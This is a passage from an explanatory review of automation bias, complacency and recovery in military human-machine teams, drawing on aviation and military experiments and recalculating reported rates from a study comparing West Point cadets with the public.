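# Automation Bias, Monitoring and Recovery in Military Human-Machine Teams

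## The human role in automated weapon systems

Many weapon systems split the work of attack or defence between people and machines. A radar and its computers may find an aircraft, label it hostile and propose a missile launch, while a soldier watches the screen and decides whether to agree. Armed forces keep people in such posts to catch the machine's mistakes and to answer for the use of force. Researchers have found that people in similar posts, mostly in civil aviation and industrial plants, often accept wrong advice, overlook rare failures and take over slowly when the automation stops working. These findings may not fully hold for missile crews or targeting staff, because an airline pilot faces no enemy and usually has more time.

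### One engagement, step by step

The sequence is clearest in an air-defence battery, a unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object and follows it as a "track". A person or the system then classifies the track as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to "identification friend or foe", a radio query that friendly aircraft answer in code. The system ranks the dangerous tracks and recommends which to engage. A person approves, the launcher fires, and the radar guides the missile. It may still be possible to abort the engagement for a short time after launch.

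Operators can automate classification, threat identification and firing one step at a time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes very similar settings in two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. At the most manual setting, a person classifies every track. At the next, the system classifies them. At the third, it also identifies the threats and leaves only the firing to the operator. At the last, it fires at anything that meets preset parameters unless a person stops it. Aegis operators can also switch on a rule that removes tracks that look false, such as weather clutter, from their screens. A person who approves a launch may therefore be relying on the machine's classification and on a display from which the machine has already removed some tracks.

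An armed drone usually has a ground crew of a pilot and a sensor operator. The autopilot holds the course, but the crew still aims the cameras and interprets the images. If the radio link fails, the crew loses control of the drone. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the jamming of such links as one reason to build more autonomy into weapons. The US Air Force is designing its collaborative combat aircraft to fly themselves while a human pilot in an accompanying aircraft oversees the use of force.

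A targeting cell is a staff group that selects targets for other units to strike, sometimes days ahead. Its software is a *decision-support system*, which analyses data and recommends an action that a person may accept or reject.

| Step | Air-defence battery | Uncrewed aircraft | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar finds and follows objects | Crew aims cameras by radio link | Staff and software collect images, intercepts and reports |
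| Classification | Operator or system labels each track | Crew and analysts judge the video, sometimes with software that marks objects | Software flags candidates and analysts check them |
| Recommendation | System ranks threats | Crew, analysts or troops on the ground propose a target | Software or analysts put forward a list |
| Approval | Operator orders the launch, or sets the system beforehand to fire by itself | A commander or controller clears the strike | A commander approves, often with legal advice |
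| Action | System launches and guides the missile | Crew releases the weapon and may guide it | A separate unit strikes |
| Stopping | Operator halts the engagement | Crew holds fire, if the link still works | Staff or the striking unit cancel before release |

The battery operator may have seconds to stop a mistake, while the targeting staff may have hours but often work from summaries of evidence that other people or programs gathered.

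### In the loop and on the loop

All three groups do some *supervisory control*, which means they set goals for an automated system, watch it and intervene when needed. For example, a battery operator might switch to automatic fire, follow the tracks and halt one engagement. A person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for approval, as a launcher does at the third setting above, and *on the loop* if the machine acts unless someone stops it, as a launcher does at the fourth.

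The U.S. Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in different terms in *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

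The loop terms match the US directive's categories only loosely. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, even though nobody approves anything after launch, provided that the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, would drop the loop terms because they suggest a continuous oversight of each shot that even conventional weapons lack. They also blur a commander's decision to authorise force with an operator's handling of one weapon. His example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships. A sailor normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track, so the human judgement lies in authorising the gun's use and in switching it to automatic. US policy accordingly calls for "appropriate levels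 of human judgment" and never mentions a loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Horowitz's complaint is valid for policy, but the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are still useful for studying mistakes if they refer to a single engagement. An inattentive operator in the loop leaves the weapon idle, while one on the loop lets it fire.

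### Names for the mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, and so to adopt its errors. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong machine advice, as when an operator fires at a friendly jet because the screen labels it hostile. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a drone crew overlooks a truck full of civilians because the detection software did not mark it.

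*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An operator who has not compared a label with the underlying radar data all week, because the labels were right last week, is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, the rejection of machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. An example is an analyst who saw the software make one false match and has since trusted only a less accurate hunch. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's reliability in each situation. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the system to recognise ballistic missiles, where it has a good record, and questions it about slow aircraft, where it has a poor one.

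People who watch a task instead of doing it lose awareness and skill, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. For example, a pilot who has let the autopilot fly for hours may not know how much fuel is left, or may land badly. *Recovery* means noticing that automation has failed, working out what is wrong, and restoring safe control or stopping the action. A drone crew has recovered if it sees the drone drifting, traces the fault to false satellite-navigation signals, and steers by another method.

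Good calibration also requires accounting for the *base rate*, which is how common the thing the system is looking for is among everything it observes. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tracks are hostile and that the software labels 99 per cent of tracks correctly, hostile or not. It will raise about 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. An operator who believes every alarm because the software is "99 per cent accurate" will be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

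None of these terms fits a person who had no means of checking. An operator with four seconds and one screen who accepts a wrong label makes the same error as a biased operator, but for a different reason, and trying harder would not have prevented it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers first described the division of labour between people and computers on a single scale, to which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank gave ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Level 5 corresponds closely to having a person "in the loop", and level 6 to having a person "on the loop".

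In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can automate four stages of a job to different levels: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A battery at its third setting is only moderately automated in choosing an action but highly automated in the other three stages, including the last, because the missile needs no human control once somebody has pressed the button. A targeting cell may have even more automation in analysis and almost none in carrying out the action. The three researchers proposed that designers judge each combination of levels first by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

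*Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history of the field that Parasuraman and Wickens helped to write, treats levels of automation as one of the field's main themes. David Kaber, a co-author, later doubted that such models describe operators in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed, adding that researchers should move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The stages remain useful for describing which part of a job a machine does, but they are weaker evidence for what its operator will do next.

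### Why aviation came first

The first autopilots appeared within ten years of the first powered flight, as Kahn and colleagues note, and computers now do so much of the routine flying that pilots respond more to the aircraft's interpretation of conditions than to the conditions themselves. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority. Airbus sets hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing uses soft limits, which pilots can override after a warning. Kahn and colleagues judge that either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and tells pilots about changes.

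Flight simulators also helped. They let researchers put one professional crew after another through the same staged failure, at realistic controls and without risking lives, which was possible in few other trades.

Public accident reports also provide evidence, because they record both what the machine displayed and how people responded. In 2010 an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) recount the Australian investigators' findings in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*. For much of the next 90 minutes the crew worked through a flood of alerts, which often directed them to repeat actions, while a fuel leak pushed the aircraft further out of balance. They found a way to land only after they set the alerts aside and asked what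 still worked. In 2007, on an American Airlines jet climbing out of St. Louis, a cockpit light signalled a stuck valve shortly before an engine caught fire. The pilots did not look up the checklist for the light, and they interrupted the engine-fire checklist several times for other tasks. US investigators blamed some of the later failures on the resulting delay. Armed forces also have simulators and investigators, but they publish much less.

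### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who mainly studied industrial plants, made the field's best-known argument in *Ironies of Automation*. The paper describes designers who think the human operator is unreliable and so automate all they can. They leave the operator with little support and "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they could not work out how to automate. The operator's main jobs are then to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes people bad at both.

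Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a beginner, overcorrecting and unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or a clumsy adjustment. Knowledge also fades, because recall depends on use. A person in control also has a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over immediately starts with almost none of this picture. Takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

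Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" because the owners installed the computer to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

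The paper's remedies depend on how much time is available to respond. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When the time available falls between these two cases, heavily drilled reactions can give operators more time to think. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

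Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The claims about attention and manual skill rest on experiments and studies of operators. The "impossible task" argument rests on reasoning alone, and it holds only where the person knows nothing that the computer does not. A battery operator who has just heard by radio that a friendly jet is coming home damaged can catch a wrong label without repeating the computer's calculation. Shutdown is also different in a battery, where ceasing fire takes one command but is the dangerous choice if the track is a real missile.

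### The dispute over the word "team"

Many researchers now speak of "teaming" where their predecessors spoke of automation. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), written partly by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes this shift. Supporters of teaming want designers to plan for people and machines to depend on each other. One example is "directability", which the glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as the ability to influence what others do and be influenced in return. A drone with this property would accept a correction to its search area in mid-flight and could also prompt its operator to look again at a vehicle.

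Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, is the leading opponent of treating machines as teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports his view that designers should build "supertools" that keep control and responsibility clearly with the user, because talk of teammates muddies responsibility and invites automation bias or algorithm aversion. He also thinks the metaphor tempts designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), his critics reply that he confuses working as a teammate with resembling a human one, and that his examples of good tools come from simpler work than the complex, parallel tasks they have in mind. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) supports teaming but holds that teammates need not have equal authority or responsibility,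 and that an AI teammate should not take control from a person.

The two camps disagree less about responsibility than they seem to. They differ over how the word *teammate* affects designers and users, which experiments could test, but the arguments on both sides are mostly about metaphors. Shneiderman's worry has some force in a weapon crew, because a commander can question and discipline a human teammate but cannot hold a classifier responsible. Still, the operator and the system depend on each other, since the operator acts on the system's labels and the system fires within limits that the operator set. The term *human-machine team* can therefore describe people and automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's work, without specifying who is responsible for the result.

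### The question of transfer

Some of these findings concern human attention and memory in general. People's attention drifts when they monitor a quiet display, their unused skills decay, and they need time to build a picture of the situation. There is little reason to expect military personnel to be different, though training and shorter watches may change how much these limits matter.

Other findings may depend on civil conditions. Nobody was trying to deceive the Qantas crew, and they had an hour and a half to respond. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, along with software errors and human error, so a military operator has to allow for faults that an enemy has caused and timed to do the most harm. Double-checking a warning usually takes a pilot little time, but a missile crew that stops to do it may lose the ship. If Jamieson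 and Skraaning are right about artificial tasks, a laboratory result may not hold in a working cockpit or control room, and one that does may still not hold in combat.

Automation bias is hard to classify as either a general human tendency or a product of the setting. People commonly save effort by relying on a source that is usually right. But the point at which they stop checking probably depends on how often the machine has been wrong, what else they can check it against, and how serious a mistake would be. A missile battery differs from an airliner in all three respects.

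## Why people follow wrong advice from a machine

In 1996 the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as the use of a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues repeat this wording in their 2017 review for NASA. A heuristic is a mental short cut that usually works. For example, a pilot who sees an engine-fire warning may act without checking the other engine instruments, because the warning seems to have settled the matter. If the warning is false, the pilot will shut down a healthy engine.

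### From the cue to the error

The machine's cue is often more conspicuous than the rest of the evidence and arrives earlier. The 2017 review describes a 1994 experiment in which a flight-planning program suggested a route while pilots were still assessing the problem. The pilots tended to favour the suggestion even when the program had an inadequate model of the situation and the route was poor.

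Once the cue arrives, the person stops searching for other evidence or searches less. The person then follows the machine's recommendation or, in an omission error, takes the lack of an alert to mean that nothing needs attention. Either way, the person may leave contrary evidence on another display unread, or may read it and give it too little weight.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of the bias. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when a battery operator fires at a track labelled hostile without checking its altitude, which is wrong for an attack. In *strong automation bias*, the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when the operator sees the altitude but still fires, assuming the computer knows better. Jovchevski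 and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deference to a higher authority. Moving the altitude reading next to the label might prevent the first mistake, but it would give the operator in the second case no new information.

### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known laboratory test in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. While using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

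Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
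| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the instruments. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but the figures in the table average 59.) The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

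The last row of the table shows that the students with the aid did better overall and did worse only on the events where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that gap as a warning about modern cockpit design, but the overall result complicates that interpretation.

Participants relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions. On average they put both figures at about 82 per cent, which meant they thought it made roughly three times as many mistakes as it did. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

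In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that those working in pairs did not do significantly better than those working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, but explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a real co-pilot has other duties, so the result for pairs does not rule out a benefit from a colleague who only checks.

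### Airline pilots and the false fire warning

Professional pilots made the same kind of error, though they have more reason to take care over a gauge than students working for course credit. In a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 per cent shut down that engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist.

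In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to act or gave a false indication. Once, the alerting system indicated an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, and every pilot shut down the working engine.

Many of the pilots who shut down the engine then explained the decision by describing other signs of fire that had not been there. The researchers called this "phantom memory", and it appeared again in a 2001 experiment with two-person crews. Two of those crews left the engine running, and both knew that nothing else on the panel had confirmed the fire. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) attributes the false memories to people's tendency to see what they expect to see,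 and suggests that experience can make it worse.

The unanimous shutdown is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, because a pilot might reasonably act on a single warning. An airliner can fly on its remaining engines, but an engine fire can destroy it. However, a pilot who had reasoned that way would not need to cite other instruments, and the false memories suggest that these pilots believed they had confirmation. It is unclear whether they misread the panel before they acted or only later came to remember signs that were not there.

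### Evidence unseen and evidence discounted

Skitka tried to separate the two forms by removing the need to search. In the first of three studies, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to an airport.

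Students' scores could range from −1, for always siding with the gauges, to +1, for always siding with the computer. The average was 0.01. Similar stories about a car with engine trouble and an overheating nuclear reactor, each with a new group of students, produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft story, most students chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people do not generally discount evidence once they have seen it, and that the errors in the simulator came from failing to look, which favours the weak form.

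The students who read the aircraft story fell into two clusters that the averages do not show, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite earlier work by Skitka's group in which the contrary evidence was easy to see, yet a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted who would follow a recommendation that the evidence contradicted. The strong form therefore seems to exist, though perhaps only in some people. The students also had an easier task than anyone in a cockpit, because the story gave the reliability of each source as a percentage. People in a cockpit do not get those figures and cannot delay the choice.

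Students showed a different bias in the car and reactor stories. When one source indicated that action was needed and the other indicated that it wasn't, they tended to follow the one that indicated action. In the reactor story, the average was +0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference was strongest when doing nothing might release radioactivity. In the car story, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

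In the earlier simulator experiments, the machine nearly always recommended an action, so some of the apparent deference to machines may have been a preference for acting. The same ambiguity could arise in air defence, where operators are expected to fire on a target labelled "hostile" and hold fire on one labelled "friend". An operator who fires on a target wrongly labelled "hostile" may be following the computer or avoiding the danger of doing nothing.

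Some people look at the contrary evidence but fail to take it in. The 2017 review describes an experiment in which Dietrich Manzey and others measured how long participants looked at the information that would have exposed a fault in the automation. Those who made a commission error had looked at it for less time than those who avoided one. Manzey suspected that they had seen the figures without absorbing them. In another study, pilots looked directly at the autopilot's mode indicator and still did not grasp that the mode had changed. Such people are not aware of a contradiction, so their error belongs with the weak form.

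Findings of this kind led Parasuraman and Manzey to connect automation bias with complacency in 2010. They argued that both result from trusting a system too much, and that in both, people turn their attention away from the evidence that would expose the system's faults. Several other reviews, including Romeo and Conti (2025), also name excessive trust as a primary cause. Mosier and Skitka had put more emphasis on effort, arguing that people have limited attention and use as little of it as they can.

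The student experiment fits the effort-saving account better, since its participants relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. But the two accounts are compatible. People who find checking tiresome need only moderate trust in an aid to stop checking it, but they may need a great deal of trust to ignore a contradiction they can plainly see. If so, saving effort explains most of the weak form, and excessive trust explains most of the strong form.

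### What raises and lowers the error

People tend to rely more on a system with a good record, but their reliance also depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens gave participants in a drone simulation an imperfect aid for detecting system failures. When the aid raised many false alarms, participants began to ignore it and missed real failures. When it mostly overlooked failures, they watched the gauges more closely but responded to its alarms faster, apparently without verifying them. Users of an aid that rarely raises false alarms are therefore more likely to act on one when it occurs, which is a commission error. A single accuracy figure, such as "95 per cent correct", is not enough to predict which habit users will form.

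Workload and time pressure both reduce checking. In a 2015 experiment that the NASA review describes, busy airline pilots tended to choose the plan at the top of a computer's list even though information was missing and a better plan was available. Mosier reports a 2007 study of pilots whose instruments disagreed. They responded sensibly at first, taking longer and double-checking more. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The effect of time pressure was worse when the instruments disagreed.

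Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Dratsch and others found in 2023 that wrong advice from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. But in the 1998 study of pilots, the more experienced were more prone to omission errors. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Novices have little judgement of their own to weigh against an explicit recommendation, while veteran pilots have flown for years on flights where the absence of an alert did mean that nothing was wrong. Attitude may matter more than hours flown, since the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

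The difficulty of checking is probably the factor that designers can influence most directly. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the evidence, including the medical studies, and found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting a heart trace with a computer's help. Researchers had long thought the bias came from dividing attention between several jobs. To check the computer's answer on a scan or heart trace, a doctor has to repeat much of the diagnosis, whereas the students could read their gauge at a glance.

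Parasuraman and Manzey add that the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. A recommendation leaves out the intermediate results that a person could have compared with other evidence. This is a greater problem for an analyst given a name on a target list than for an operator given a label beside a radar track, because the analyst may have to go back through intercepts and images from several sources to check the name.

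Some modern systems give reasons for their advice, but experiments with pilots suggest that explanations can reassure people without helping them find mistakes. In one experiment, pilots trusted an emergency-landing planner most when it explained the logic behind its recommendation. In another, giving reasons made pilots trust a system more when its information was poor, but made no difference to their trust when the information was good. The quality of their decisions did not change in either case. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the user can check separately, such as the radar reading on which a label depends.

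### Being wrong without being biased

Anyone who follows a good but imperfect adviser will sometimes be wrong. In the student experiment, a person who obeyed the aid blindly would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events, while the average student without an aid responded correctly to about 84. Blind obedience was therefore a better policy than working alone for the average student, even though it guaranteed 12 errors. It was a poor policy only compared with using the aid as a prompt and glancing at the instruments before responding.

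Whether the glance is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If the advice is wrong 6 per cent of the time and a check always exposes the mistake, checking is worthwhile whenever the harm from a mistake would be more than about 17 times as great as the effort of checking. In an airliner, a glance at a gauge is easily worthwhile. The students' mistakes had no consequences outside the experiment, so some of them may have reasonably judged that the glance was not worth the effort. But the students with the aid gained little by looking less. They did no better at the joystick task than the others and did not find the work any easier.

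The same inequality helps with a dispute about how closely people should watch reliable machines. Neville Moray and others have argued that a well-calibrated person monitors a system only as often as its reliability warrants. Mosier and colleagues object that modern aircraft automation is so reliable that pilots following this rule would hardly monitor it. The objection is sound if the rule considers reliability alone. When the loss is included, even a very small *p* can justify frequent checks, because *L* may be several hundred lives. In a missile battery, checking can do just as much harm, since a real missile keeps approaching while the operator looks. The inequality gives no general answer there, and the right choice depends on how many seconds are left.

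Jovchevski and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They count an error as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence available. They also exclude errors by people whose workload was unreasonable. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding that workload makes the bias worse, because workload then counts both as a cause of the bias and as a reason to call the error something else. A workable test is whether a competent person could have made the check in the time available. If so, the workload helps explain the bias, and if not, whoever designed the job is at fault.

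### What an experiment has to measure

To tell whether people made wrong decisions because they were biased or unlucky, researchers have to record more than the number of errors. They also need to know what evidence was available, whether each person consulted it and what they understood from it.

| What happened | What the experiment must record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No contrary evidence was available, or there was no time to consult it | Contents of the displays; time that a check takes | Error without bias |
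| The person checked as often as the stakes warranted, and this mistake slipped through | Checking over many trials, including those where the machine was right | Reasonable reliance |
| Worthwhile evidence was available and the person did not consult it | Eye movements or requests for data | Weak automation bias |
| The person looked at the evidence but did not take it in | Eye movements, and questions about the evidence immediately afterwards | Weak automation bias |
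| The person understood the evidence and followed the machine | The same, plus the known reliability of each source | Strong automation bias, unless the machine was the better source |

The exception in the last row matters because someone who trusts a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time over a gauge that is right 50 per cent of the time has weighed the evidence correctly, even when the gauge turns out to be right.

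An experiment also needs a comparison group. For omission errors, this can be a group that handles the same events without the aid, as in the 1999 experiment. Commission errors are harder to test this way, because people without the aid never receive its wrong advice. The nearest equivalent is a group that gets the same wrong advice from another source, such as a human colleague with an equally good record. If people follow the colleague just as often, the errors come from a general habit of taking advice and have little to do with automation. The 1992 comparison of automated and traditional checklists came closest to this design, and its gap of 50 percentage points is the best sign in these early studies that the automation itself made a difference.

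The 1999 experiment met several of these requirements. The contrary evidence was always on the screen and correct, and the students knew it. But the experimenters did not track where the students looked, so they could not tell students who never looked at the gauge from those who looked and obeyed the aid anyway. Asking participants afterwards would not reliably separate the two, because a pilot with a phantom memory of the fire would sincerely report having checked.

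## Experiments on automation bias in military tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on reliance in a military task. About 9,000 adult members of the public, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. About half of the advice came from an algorithm and half from a human analyst. Most of the early aviation studies lacked this comparison.

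### The aircraft-identification task

Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they had been right. Ten test pictures followed, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features partly or completely hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or an analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the job or as still in testing and training. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

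Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the adviser with extensive testing was wrong about as often as the one still in training. Participants could not have known this.

The main measure was how often people changed their answers. The researchers combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. With other characteristics held constant, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know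 a lot can tell when to question it.

The curve is evidence about reliance, but it does not show who made more mistakes, because a change of answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The 25 per cent at the peak may include as many corrected answers as new errors. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86.

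Less skilled people also changed their answer more often after the algorithm's advice. Those who got none of the practice pictures right did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. People deferred most to the human analyst when the adviser had extensive testing, but deferred more to the algorithm when the adviser was still in training, so they showed no general preference for machines.

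### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers reasoned that officers might rely on machines more than civilians do because modern combat pressures them to decide quickly. But military training and West Point's courses on AI might have the opposite effect.

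For the main comparison, the researchers used only the easier pictures, where participants could have checked the advice against the visible features. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The researchers counted rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, and its rate was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as reluctant to accept good advice.

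### Recalculating the rates

The adjusted estimates come from a regression on only the trials with wrong advice. This, rather than the adjustment itself, is probably why they are about twice the raw estimates. Each participant saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, which should give about 1,560 trials with an algorithm for the public and 524 for the cadets. The paper's totals are close to these, at 1,592 and 516, so they must include trials in which the algorithm was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Leaving those trials out halves the denominators and raises the raw estimates to 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, almost exactly the adjusted figures.

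The same problem affects the aversion figures more seriously. The researchers defined "following" advice as changing one's answer to match it. A person who had already given the right answer and then received the same answer from the algorithm had nothing to change. Such cases did arise, since the paper's example screen shows an analyst confirming a participant's answer of "friendly".

The counts indicate that the paper classed these people as averse. The algorithm should have been right in about 796 of the public's trials, and the paper records 718 cases of aversion. All 718 could be real rejections only if the public's first answers were wrong nine times out of ten. The cadets' 229 cases out of about 258 would require nearly the same error rate, yet the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right.

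A fairer rate would count only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. The paper does not report that number, but practice accuracy (52 per cent for the public and 77 per cent for the cadets) allows a rough estimate.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with advice from the algorithm | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| – as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
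| – as a share of trials with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| – as a share of trials where wrong advice contradicted a right answer | about 35% | about 10% |
| Recorded as averse | 718 | 229 |
| – as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Kept a wrong answer, as a share of trials where right advice contradicted it | about 80% | about 51% |

By these estimates, the cadets were less likely to abandon a right answer and more likely to abandon a wrong one.

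The estimates for aversion depend heavily on the assumed accuracy, and performance during practice may be a poor guide to it. The table implies that the public switched to wrong advice in 35 per cent of disagreements and to right advice in only 20 per cent, which is strange for people who could barely tell the aircraft apart. The two rates would be equal, at 28 per cent, if the public's first answers had been right about 65 per cent of the time. Perhaps they improved with practice. If both groups had been right 65 per cent of the time, they would have kept nearly the same share of their contradicted wrong answers, 72 per cent for the public and 68 per cent for the cadets. The gap in following wrong advice would remain large, at 28 per cent for the public and 12 per cent for the cadets.

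The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often therefore still holds after the recalculation, but the finding that they were equally averse and the claim that aversion was many times more common than automation bias in both groups do not. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Apparently, it also cannot separate either of these from agreement.

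### Skill as a rival explanation

A person who cannot identify the aircraft has good reason to accept advice. Let *a* be the chance that the participant's first answer is right and *r* the chance that the adviser is right. If the two make their mistakes independently and then disagree, the chance that the adviser is the one who is right is

*r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*a*].

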